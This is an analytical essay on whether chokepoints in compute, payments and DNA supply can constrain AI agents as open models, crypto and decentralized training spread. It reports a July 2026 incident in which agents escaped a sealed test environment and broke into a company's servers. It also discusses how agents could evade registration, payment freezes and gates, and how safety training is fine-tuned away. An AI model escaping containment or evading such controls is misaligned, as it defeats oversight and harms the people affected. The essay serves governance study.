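# Whether infrastructure consolidation preserves chokepoints as automation spreads

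## What a chokepoint is and when concentration creates one

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent can telephone a business or buy goods online, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes. It usually does this by sending commands to other companies' software. An actuation channel is any route by which an agent's output changes something in the world, such as a payment, a purchase order or a command to a machine.

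Agents are gaining more of these channels, and people disagree about what this means for safety. Some argue that the channels still run through a few cloud providers, payment companies, chip makers and DNA synthesis vendors, and that those companies can check dangerous actions. Others expect agents to bypass them by using models that run on their owners' hardware, blockchain financial services with no company in the middle, and open hardware designs. Comparing the two positions requires knowing what makes a company impossible to avoid, and a large market share is a poor guide to that.

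### One order for a reagent

Suppose a university laboratory is running low on polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA, and a researcher tells an AI agent to order more. The agent's model runs on a cloud provider's servers. The agent searches several suppliers' catalogues, picks one supplier, fills in the order form and pays with the laboratory's card. A payment processor passes the charge to the card network, the laboratory's bank approves it, and a courier delivers the enzyme.

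Each of these companies could have stopped the purchase. The supplier could have asked for proof that the buyer is a registered laboratory, the bank could have declined the charge, and the cloud provider could have closed the account. A chokepoint is a supplier or facility, or a small set of them, that an action must pass through and that can observe and refuse it, so the power to refuse is not enough. The courier does not meet this definition because it sees only a sealed carton. The bank sees an amount and a merchant's name, which may not be enough to judge the purchase. The supplier sees exactly what the agent ordered, but if five other suppliers sell the same enzyme, the agent can order from one of them instead. A bypass route is a way to complete the same action without passing through the chokepoint.

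The check at a chokepoint allows an action only if it meets stated conditions, such as that the buyer is registered or that the substance is not on a list.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. The idea has a new use with AI agents, because the main author of the misconduct may be hard to find. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect millions of agents to take billions of actions across the economy, and point out that AIs can copy, split and merge, so it may be unclear which one caused an accident. A supplier checking an order before shipping has an easier task than a court looking for a defendant afterwards. The supplier needs to see the order and perhaps a credential that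 ties the agent to a person or company, a link that Chan and colleagues call identity binding.

### Why formal checks need a place the action cannot avoid

Much of the interest in gates comes from researchers who want mathematical guarantees about AI. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written specification, and nobody knows how to do this for the whole behaviour of a large language model. Verifying the model's actions before it takes them looks more feasible, at least where the consequences are grave.

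Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, observe that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before a machine carries it out. The AI can remain a black box as long as it supplies a proof that its action is safe. Finding such a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes little compute. A complete checker for MetaMath, a language for machine-readable proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python. They argue that a small, trusted checker could therefore restrain an AI far more intelligent than its builders. They would apply these contracts first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them.

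A larger group developed the idea a year later in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In their design, a world model predicts what an output would do, a safety specification sets out the acceptable effects, and a verifier proves that the output meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. No output reaches the world until the verifier approves it. In their DNA synthesis example, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin.

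Their full programme covers everything a system does, but a calculation in the same paper supports a narrower version that checks only high-consequence actions. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is 99.9% for a single action but only about 37% for a plan of a thousand steps. It therefore makes sense to focus the proof on the step that ships the DNA, if one can find that step. Dalrymple and colleagues include building synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that do not need a complex specification.

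Engineers are already building more modest gates around agents' software. An August 2026 survey describes monitors that add only milliseconds of delay per rule, but its list of open problems includes translating plain-language instructions into formal rules and scaling these methods (*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026)).

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a "Command Gate" in which the model proposes an action from a finite list, a rule-based program with no language model in it allows or denies the action, and a separate adapter carries out allowed actions. The paper's theorem is that no sequence of model outputs can then bring about a denied action. The theorem assumes that the program is correct and that every action passes through it, a property security engineers call complete mediation. The model can still propose unsafe actions.

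Other designs do less checking. Under *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent using an unverified skill must wait for a person before each irreversible action, but not before reversible ones. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) accepts that a gate will sometimes refuse a valid action, because one can recover from a refusal but often not from a bad action that went through. It assumes that the agent may be buggy but is not malicious, and that the executor does not bypass the check.

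Inside one company's software, an engineer can make that assumption true by removing the agent's other tools, but nobody designs the full set of routes in the wider economy. Whether a gate on DNA orders provides complete mediation depends on who else sells DNA, which no proof about the gate can settle. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that people with bad intentions can run open AI models on whatever hardware they can get. They propose gates along the whole chain. In their scenario, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The group would need safety proofs for the design software, the data-centre chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones. This gives the defender several chances to stop the attack, but each depends on the group being unable to get an ungated version of the same software or machine.

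### Counting independent routes

Graph theory gives an exact way to count how many companies must refuse a transaction to block it. In the graph, one dot represents the agent, another represents the result it wants, such as a paid invoice, and the rest represent every company or service that could stand between them. A line joins two dots wherever one can hand the transaction to the other. The minimum vertex cut is the smallest set of in-between dots whose removal leaves no path from the agent to the invoice. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the size of this set equals the largest number of paths that share no in-between dot, provided that the agent and the invoice are not joined directly. So the number of companies that must refuse equals the number of independent routes, which may be far smaller than the total number of routes.

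Suppose 1,000 purchasing applications all pay through the same two payment processors. The agent has 2,000 routes, one for each pairing of an application with a processor. But among any three routes, at least two share a processor, so only two routes can be independent. The minimum cut is also two, and all 2,000 routes fail if both processors refuse a payment. If software firms launch another 9,000 applications on the same processors, the agent has 20,000 routes, but the minimum cut is still two.

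If one of the 1,000 applications can also pay by direct transfer of a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to hold the value of a currency, the agent gains only one route, its 2,001st. But the cut rises to three, because the transfer uses neither processor. The third member of the cut might be the company that issues the token, if that company can block transfers, or the application itself. A long list of new things that agents can do is therefore weak evidence that chokepoints are disappearing, unless we also know whether any of them avoids the companies that the others depend on.

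A cut blocks the agent only if every member refuses. If one processor installs a gate and the other does not, half of the 2,000 routes remain open, and the agent needs only one of them. But the defender can choose the stage at which to cut. If the map is extended from the paid invoice to the enzyme in the laboratory's freezer, and a single company makes that enzyme, then the company is a cut by itself, however many ways there are to pay it.

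The count is accurate only if the map includes every dependency and every route. If the two processors rent servers from the same cloud provider and cannot run without it, the true cut is one. If the map leaves out a colleague down the hall with a spare vial, the true cut is larger than the map shows. The simple version of the theorem also ignores price, so a route that costs a hundred times as much as another counts the same. For a buyer on a small budget, it makes sense to erase the routes that buyer cannot afford and count again, so the same market can have different cuts for different buyers. Some dots are also useless to a defender because the companies there cannot tell a dangerous action from a harmless one.

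### Concentration and control

Small cuts often occur where there are few firms, so the usual measures of market concentration are a rough guide to chokepoints. A firm's market share is its percentage of all sales in the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all the firms' shares, which gives large firms extra weight. The HHI is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market of a hundred equal firms.

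Two hypothetical markets sell the same reagent. In Market A, three firms hold 30% each and apply a gate, while ten small firms hold 1% each and refuse to check anyone. In Market B, thirty firms have equal shares, and the law requires all of them to apply the gate.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 13 | 30 |
| Combined share of the three largest | 90% | 10% |
| HHI | 2,710 | 333 |
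| Firms that apply the gate | 3 | 30 |
| Share of sales without a gate | 10% | 0% |

Market A is about eight times as concentrated as Market B by the HHI, but its gate fails because a customer refused by the three large firms can order from any of the other ten. The outcome depends on residual supply, which is what a refused customer can still obtain from suppliers that do not apply the gate. Blocking a customer in Market A would take refusals from all thirteen suppliers, and only three refuse. The gate works in Market B because all thirty suppliers apply it.

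How much a residual supply of 10% matters depends on how much the customer needs. Suppose Market A fills a million equal orders a year, and the ten small firms fill 100,000 of them. A person who wants one dangerous vial needs only one of those orders. A buyer who wants a fifth of the year's output cannot get it from the ten firms unless they expand, which takes time. Gates therefore work better on goods that are dangerous only in bulk. Computing power is the standard example, because it is also detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

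If the large firms' checks are a nuisance, the residual supply will grow beyond 10%, because legitimate customers who tire of the paperwork give small firms a reason to expand. Cowen and Pearson make a similar point about banks in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay on whether agents should have to hold capital. They argue that a capital requirement of 80% would push a good deal of lending to less regulated firms.

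Concentration does help a defender in other ways. Three firms are easier to persuade, inspect and sue than thirty, and a determined buyer has fewer of them to try. Suppose each gate independently misses a dangerous order 2% of the time. A buyer who tries all thirty firms in Market B has about a 45% chance of getting through (1 − 0.98³⁰). If three gated firms made up the entire market, the chance would be about 6%. The thirty firms could close much of that gap if they organised a way to tell one another whom they had refused.

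Concentration sometimes produces a chokepoint without any law requiring it. *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel's reply to Cowen and Pearson, gives the example of email. Because email runs on an open protocol, there was nowhere to tax or block spam until a handful of providers came to hold most inboxes and learned to filter it. This is a good example, but concentration works better for email than it does in general. A spammer has to get past the provider that holds the recipient's inbox, whereas a buyer of reagents can look for a more lenient supplier.

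### Who is trying to get through

The answer also depends on the actor, and three test cases cover most of the ground.

An ordinary firm that deploys agents has a bank account, regular suppliers and a reputation. When a supplier asks for a licence number, the firm sends it. Its agents are more likely to order the wrong thing by mistake than to plot against the supplier. *Look Before You Leap* assumes this kind of agent, which is buggy but not malicious. For such a firm, the gate in Market A works nearly as well as the gate in Market B, because the firm has little reason to seek out one of the ten small sellers.

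A small group or lone agent that wants to avoid checks will look for a seller that doesn't apply them. It has little money and perhaps little skill, but it needs only one such seller, so the checks can stop it only if no such seller remains. The lone agent may be what Cowen and Pearson call "untethered", meaning that nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. They say this could happen if someone releases an agent on purpose, its maker dies or disappears, or the company that formally owns it is an empty shell. Such an agent might also pay a person to open an account for it, which would get it past a gate that checks only identity.

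A state has options that the other two lack. It can build its own supply, order firms on its territory to serve it, or issue its own buyers any licence they need. A chokepoint abroad may still delay it, possibly for years if the good is hard to make. States also write the laws that would bind the thirty firms in Market B, but one country's law does not bind a supplier in another unless the supplier chooses to follow it.

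These cases show that stopping a determined actor and shaping what most agents do are separate aims, though people often confuse them. Cowen and Pearson would require agents to show credentials when they buy computing power, but they admit that private hardware, stolen credentials and providers that ignore the rule would leave gaps. They write that the rule would mostly catch agents that were law-abiding to begin with. Broughel replies that this is true of regulation in general. Banks must check who their customers are, and nobody proposes dropping that requirement because some customers get through with false identities or shell companies. He would judge a regime by whether it improves behaviour at the margin.

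That seems right for harms that add up over many actions, such as spam and petty fraud, where stopping half of the attempts prevents roughly half of the damage. It is less reassuring where one success could be catastrophic. A gate that turns away 99 of every 100 people who try to order a pathogen's DNA greatly reduces the danger and is well worth having, but the hundredth person still gets the DNA. If the other 99 can find a seller like the ten in Market A, the gate only delays them.

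## The case that consolidation keeps chokepoints available

An AI agent may be hard to identify and impossible to jail, but it still has to get its supplies from someone. The case for relying on chokepoints starts there, and it has four premises:

1. An agent that acts at scale needs computing power, money and physical goods.
2. Economies of scale and network effects keep the suppliers of these things few.
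3. The suppliers can observe what their customers do and can refuse to serve them.
4. Law can require the suppliers to observe and refuse.

If all four are true, a government can limit what agents do by regulating companies, which have offices, licences and something to lose. It doesn't have to find or understand any particular agent. The writers who developed this argument focus on different supplies, and most of them claim less than the list suggests.

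### What an agent has to buy

The most developed version of this argument concerns computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with datasets, algorithms and trained models. Once someone publishes any of those, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, but two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time.

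"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why governments can control computing power. Computing power is detectable, because a large AI installation needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can shut a user out by disconnecting the network or the power. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper was written, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML made, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs.

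Only big installations are easy to detect, though. A satellite photograph may reveal a data centre, but not which models run inside, let alone that one of them is ordering a reagent. Sastry and colleagues note that the owner would have to monitor and report the models in use, which raises privacy concerns. Their case is also mostly about training, which takes far more computing power than running one copy of the finished model. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips. But running models uses most of AI's computing power in total, so a company with a million busy agents needs data centres much as a developer does.

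Access to money matters after a model has been trained, when it is being put to work. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton finds the same four properties in finance. He works on payments at the Bank but writes in his own name. An agent that can pay can hire people for tasks it cannot do, advertise, or rent more computing power and copy itself. Denton proposes that regulators grant agents revocable access to finance, with measures such as registering the wallets they control, capping the size and number of their payments, and preparing powers to cut them off in high-risk situations. Withdrawing access would serve as a "kill switch", because an AI system cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy without financial access.

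These tools look useful for an ordinary firm. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A low spending limit would have prevented that.

A payment freeze can do less than the term "kill switch" suggests. An agent without a bank account keeps running for as long as someone has paid for its computing power, and many harmful acts involve no purchase. Cowen and Pearson open their essay with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment, found an internet connection and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A payment freeze would not have interrupted any of those steps. No agent can run without computing power, which is why Cowen and Pearson would start checking credentials there.

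### Why the suppliers stay few

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global economic networks tend to grow hubs, and describes several ways this happens. Newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has many connections. A service becomes more useful as more people use it. Well-connected firms also learn more from their position, which attracts further partners. Once a hub exists, a rival needs more than a better product, because it must persuade many users to move together. This tendency is the main reason to expect that a government writing rules for today's suppliers will not face a thousand new ones a few years later.

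Their main example is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they worried about depending on a system that a New York competitor was building. When it carried its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Its dominance was a by-product of the founders' effort to make messaging among themselves efficient.

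Email is a harder test because its design gives nobody a central position. Broughel imagines a tax of a penny per message. Spam exists because sending ten million messages costs no more than sending one, so the tax would end it without anyone having to tell spam from ordinary mail. But nobody could collect the tax, because much of the traffic comes from hijacked computers, whose owners would get the bills. The big inbox providers controlled spam with filters instead, and the protocol stayed open.

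Denton expects something similar in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain carry out transactions that a company would otherwise handle. He thinks exchanges and stablecoin issuers are likely to become hubs over time, whatever the founders of these networks intended.

The email example shows that an open technology can acquire private chokepoints, but it is weaker evidence about whether the companies that control them will want to use them. Inbox providers filter spam because their own customers hate it. A cloud provider's customer is the person running the agent, and the person the agent might harm is usually someone else. Cloud providers and other suppliers to agents may therefore need a legal reason to intervene.

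Some markets never consolidate in this way. Oil, Farrell and Newman's example, has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. They add that commodities with many suppliers and no shared network infrastructure probably fall outside their theory. Many laboratory supplies and machine parts are probably more like oil than SWIFT. The premise that suppliers stay few is therefore much stronger for computing power and bank payments than for physical goods in general.

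### Observing, refusing and the law

Farrell and Newman distinguish two kinds of power that a state has when it has authority over a hub. The state can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

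Governments eventually gained access to SWIFT's records and the power to cut banks off from its messaging network, but it took them twenty years. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sought access to the records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the data to trace terrorist networks. In 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The European Union banned financial messaging services for those banks soon afterwards, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the ban a top priority in the nuclear negotiations.

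On the internet, by contrast, the United States had jurisdiction over the dominant companies and used it for large-scale surveillance, but it seldom pressed them to cut anyone off. Farrell and Newman explain that it lacked the legal tools to do so, and that successive administrations believed an open internet served American interests. A concentrated supplier is therefore only a potential chokepoint until a government has both the legal power and the will to use it. For AI agents, most of the law that would grant that power does not yet exist.

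In the Iranian case, SWIFT also knew which banks were Iranian, so it refused them by name and did not have to judge whether any particular payment was dangerous. Many cases involving agents will lack this advantage, because nobody has a name to list for an untethered agent.

### Agents as stateless ships

Cowen and Pearson get around this by reversing the presumption. A provider would turn away any agent that cannot identify itself, rather than keep a list of banned customers. They borrow a comparison with shipping from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center. A ship acquires rights and a supervisor by registering with a state. Opinio Juris' *One Ship and Three Identities* (2026) explains that a ship with a nationality may fly its state's flag and is under that state's jurisdiction and control. A ship with no nationality has no state to answer for it. Rajagopalan would treat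 an unregistered agent as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", which "every compliant provider may refuse". Broughel says that nobody compels a stateless ship to take a flag, but that docking anywhere without one will be very hard.

The check could use ordinary cryptography. In a design that Cowen and Pearson take from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, an authority signs a digital certificate that contains a public key, and the agent holds the matching private key. To rent computing power, the agent would present the certificate and sign its request with the private key. The provider could check the signature against the public key and refuse the request if they do not match. A second way to enforce registration would be to make anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what that agent does. Most companies would then refuse such agents to protect themselves.

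Cowen and Pearson call all this an exploratory test, not a recommendation. Registration is only one of several things a capital requirement for agents would need.

The comparison with ships has limits. A ship is a single valuable object that a court can have seized and sold to pay the people it harmed. An agent can run as many copies at once, and it can leak its private key on purpose, after which a signature no longer shows who signed. The comparison does hold in one worrying respect. The law of the sea lets each state set its own conditions for registration, as Opinio Juris notes, so a shipowner can look for a lenient state. Cowen and Pearson expect agents to shop for lenient jurisdictions too, and to do it better than companies can.

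### What the proponents concede

Cowen and Pearson admit that registration would mainly catch law-abiding agents. They also narrow their claim in a footnote, saying that checks on computing power might work as long as a few firms own most of the computing power on the market, and that small providers abroad would weaken those checks. The proposal therefore depends on consolidation but does nothing to produce it. Even full compliance would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machine.

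Cryptocurrency is another gap in this case. Denton replies that agents will still need the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money. Cowen and Pearson reply that people sell computing power, hardware and energy for human money, so an agent can only partly use wealth it holds outside that system. Both replies are strongest for an agent that has to keep buying things. If its owner has already bought the hardware, the agent needs little more than electricity, and controls introduced after the purchase will not affect it.

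Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and they warn that using a hub as a weapon changes that balance. After the United States cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT may help explain Russia's reported interest in a blockchain-based payment system.

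A chokepoint that stops only pathogen orders should provoke less of this than a sanctions regime, because few governments want strangers placing such orders. On the related question of legitimacy, Broughel defends chokepoints when a public law directs them at conduct that nobody supports. In Operation Choke Point, by contrast, US officials pressed banks to drop lawful businesses.

### How good the enforcement has to be

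Denton responds to the gaps by arguing that "enforcement need not be perfect" as long as it adds enough friction to unwanted behaviour. Broughel's test is much the same, asking whether a regime improves behaviour at the margin.

The argument holds for ordinary misuse, and a small fee on each transaction, which Broughel suggests for agents, shows why. Suppose a fraudster's agent sends a million payment requests, one in 10,000 succeeds, and each success brings in $50. The fraudster earns $5,000, but a fee of one cent per request would cost $10,000, so the scheme would lose money. An honest firm that makes 2,000 payments a month would pay $20 a month. The fee works without anyone having to recognise fraudulent requests, and little is lost if a few fraudsters avoid it.

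A one-cent fee won't deter someone who needs only one transaction, so preventing a catastrophic act requires a gate that can recognise and refuse it. If such a gate stops each serious attempt with probability b, independently of the others, then N(1 − b) of N attempts succeed on average, and the damage from ordinary misuse falls steadily as b rises. A catastrophe requires only one success, and the chance of at least one is 1 − bᴺ. If b is 90%, the gate prevents nine-tenths of ordinary damage however many attempts there are, but the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty.

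An imperfect gate is therefore very useful when few people try to cause a catastrophe, but much less useful when many do. Cowen and Pearson's own forecast points towards the second case, since they expect an enormous number of agents and write that "a very small minority of bad or careless actors could wreak havoc".

The attempts may not be independent either, since an agent that finds a bypass can share it. Cowen and Pearson compare switches for shutting agents down to antibiotics. If the treatment is imperfect, the resistant ones survive and multiply. The same would apply to Denton's financial switch if agents that had learned to do without banks could copy themselves.

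The panopticon effect is a better argument for imperfect gates. A catastrophic plan usually takes many steps, and a defender who keeps good records has to notice only one of them. If a plan needs ten purchases and each has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An alarm is useful only if someone investigates before the plan is complete, and if honest customers do not set off so many alarms that nobody looks. Registration would help by letting suppliers link one agent's purchases. An attacker who divides the purchases among stolen identities, or does most of the work on private hardware, would lower the 20% chance.

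For the gravest risks, Sastry and colleagues argue that rules about how people use finished models would be inadequate on their own. A single copy runs on so little computing power that nobody can reliably find every copy, and thieves may steal a model that its developer never released. They would therefore add controls earlier, while a developer still needs a large cluster to train the model. Few organisations can attempt such training, and they have trouble hiding it, so N is small and b can be high. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some narrow but dangerous models need little computing power, and that better algorithms and chips will require regulators to keep revising their thresholds. Controls on training also come too late for any model that people have already downloaded.

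## The case that open and decentralized technology dissolves them

Controls on computing power and payments work on people who still have to buy something from a company that can refuse them. The opposing argument is that fewer and fewer people will have to. It has five premises:

1. Creating a capability takes scarce resources, but using it takes far fewer.
2. Nobody can recall copies of a model once they are public.
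3. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling.
4. Some networks have no operator whom a government can order to refuse.
5. A determined actor needs only one open route.

People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from this. The strong one is that chokepoints disappear and governments lose the ability to check what agents do. The weak one is that chokepoints still work for most users but no longer constrain a capable minority. The weak conclusion assumes much less, and the main writers on this side hold views closer to it than their most quotable lines suggest.

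### Control through the model's owner

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, states the strong version of this case in *Import AI 443*, the February 2026 issue of his newsletter. He writes that when open-weight models become good enough to support agents like those on Moltbook, the ability to control the agents through proprietary platforms "drops to zero". Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post to one another. It builds on OpenClaw, a program that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. One post Clark noticed described how it feels for an agent to switch its underlying model from Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic controls, to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

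Clark added that such agents would spread as far as available computing power allows. So the zero applies only to the rules that a model's owner sets for its customers, and chips would still limit anyone who wants to run agents in large numbers. Clark raised the point about agents in a list of open questions and gave no date.

### Why a capability gets cheaper

The economic half of the argument predates today's agents. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) adapts a 2020 model of data efficiency to computing power. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations at current hardware prices, and current algorithms turn those operations into performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). As both functions improve over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can train a model that reaches it (the access effect). Any given budget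 also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead (the performance effect).

Their figures show how fast training costs can fall. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better image-recognition algorithms halved the computing power needed every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost every six and a half months, which would reduce $1,000 to about $6 in four years. Their one language-model example is similar. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs kept halving every six and a half months, matching a model that cost $100 million would cost $100,000 about five and a half years later.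 This is a rough estimate at best, because the nine-month figure comes from image recognition.

The performance effect gives reason to expect that there will still be few leading developers, but it does not keep older capabilities scarce. Pilz and colleagues hope that the leaders will use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very good protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxin designed with the help of a weaker one.

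All of this assumes that people train their own models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, others pay only for the download and a machine to run it on. Pilz and colleagues describe the resulting spread as irreversible.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how fast the best models are improving has a frontier target, and can concentrate on a few huge computing clusters. Keeping one skill out of the wrong hands, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, is a fixed-capability target, and that skill gets easier to obtain every year. Toner says that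 a task which needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

She asks readers to imagine a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, but they still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

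Toner still supports targeted delays, because they lengthen what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability. Governments should use that time to strengthen their defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. So she would give up on one chokepoint, access to the model, partly to build up another. She also says that her argument does not cover frontier targets or the risk that AI systems themselves take control. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to put more effort into adaptation, because controlling which capabilities spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply.

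### Where the demand goes

Restricting open-weight models might also make things worse. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments do so without offering a monitored alternative, users will move to providers that nobody monitors. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes with poorer countries in mind. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions that offer GPUs. For many of the others, downloading someone else's model is one of the few ways to have capable AI under their own control.

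His evidence that demand moves is suggestive but indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The smuggling shows that people can get around chip controls. The employees were evading their employers, but many of them may have been using large providers that keep good records. Showing that restricting models reduces oversight overall would require comparing how much activity is visible before and after a restriction, and neither figure provides that comparison.

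Gomes is more persuasive on the weakness of safeguards inside a model. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customization service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Keeping a model closed therefore does not protect its safety training if customers can retrain it. But a company that runs the model can notice what a customer is doing and close the account, which no one can do when the customer is running a downloaded copy.

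He proposes another chokepoint as the remedy. Chips would attest to what they are running, and chips without such attestation could do only a limited amount of computing. This would let people share models widely while keeping a check in the hardware, though chips already in use would lack that check for years.

### A ledger with no owner

For payments, the argument goes back to 2008, when someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the white paper that introduced Bitcoin. Nakamoto wanted people to pay one another online without a financial institution in between. Every participating computer can keep a copy of the full payment record. Computers compete to add the next batch of payments by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the others accept the chain of batches that took the most computation to produce. Decentralized finance grew out of this design.

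If one computer leaves a payment out, another can include it in a later batch, so one participant's refusal only delays the payment. To block it reliably, a government would have to control most of the network's processing power, wherever in the world that is. Blockchains that run programs make loans and exchanges similarly hard to block.

The ledger has this property, but not everything recorded on it does. To hold dollars, an agent will probably use a stablecoin, which the issuing company can often freeze.

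### Training without a data centre

Sastry and colleagues propose controls on training that assume it needs a large cluster. Several projects are instead trying to train models on machines scattered across the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large cloud company splitting one training run across several of its own sites, which leaves the same few companies in charge.

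The main obstacle to decentralized training is communication. In the simplest arrangement, every participant holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different text and sends the others its proposed changes after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years. Developers reduce the communication by letting each participant train for many steps between exchanges, then sending only the largest changes, heavily rounded. This makes training somewhat less efficient, and going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing power by a third.

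*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, June 2026) describes a different approach, meant to let ordinary consumer machines train models too large for any one of them to hold. In normal training, the error signal has to travel back through every layer, so a machine that holds an early layer must wait for those that hold later ones. BlockTrain divides the model into blocks and trains each to recover the correct text from a version with noise added. Each block is trained at a different noise level, so separate machines can train the blocks and join them afterwards.

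The experiments are far smaller than that ambition. Toth and Oprisa trained a model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and reached a cross-entropy of 1.359, against about 1.32 for a conventionally trained model (lower is better). Their model's dimensions match one they list elsewhere at 40 million parameters, and it trained on a single GPU. They also ran the system over the public internet on three hosts with data-centre processors, where a short run reached 1.811. They only simulated unreliable home connections, and in those tests quality held up when 86% of updates arrived in time but fell sharply below about 60%. The paper also describes a model of 75.8 billion parameters, but it was filled with random numbers to test speed. BlockTrain therefore provides evidence that the method can learn, but none so far that consumer machines can train a large model with it.

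*Agora* (2026) is a much stronger test. Its developers trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer GPUs, plus a few machines run by the operators. Anyone could join, and the model learned about as well as a centrally trained reference model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run, also open to anyone, whose model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6%.

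| | BlockTrain, best run | Agora | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 0.04 billion | 8.6 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | WikiText | 500 billion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Machines | one GPU | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs |
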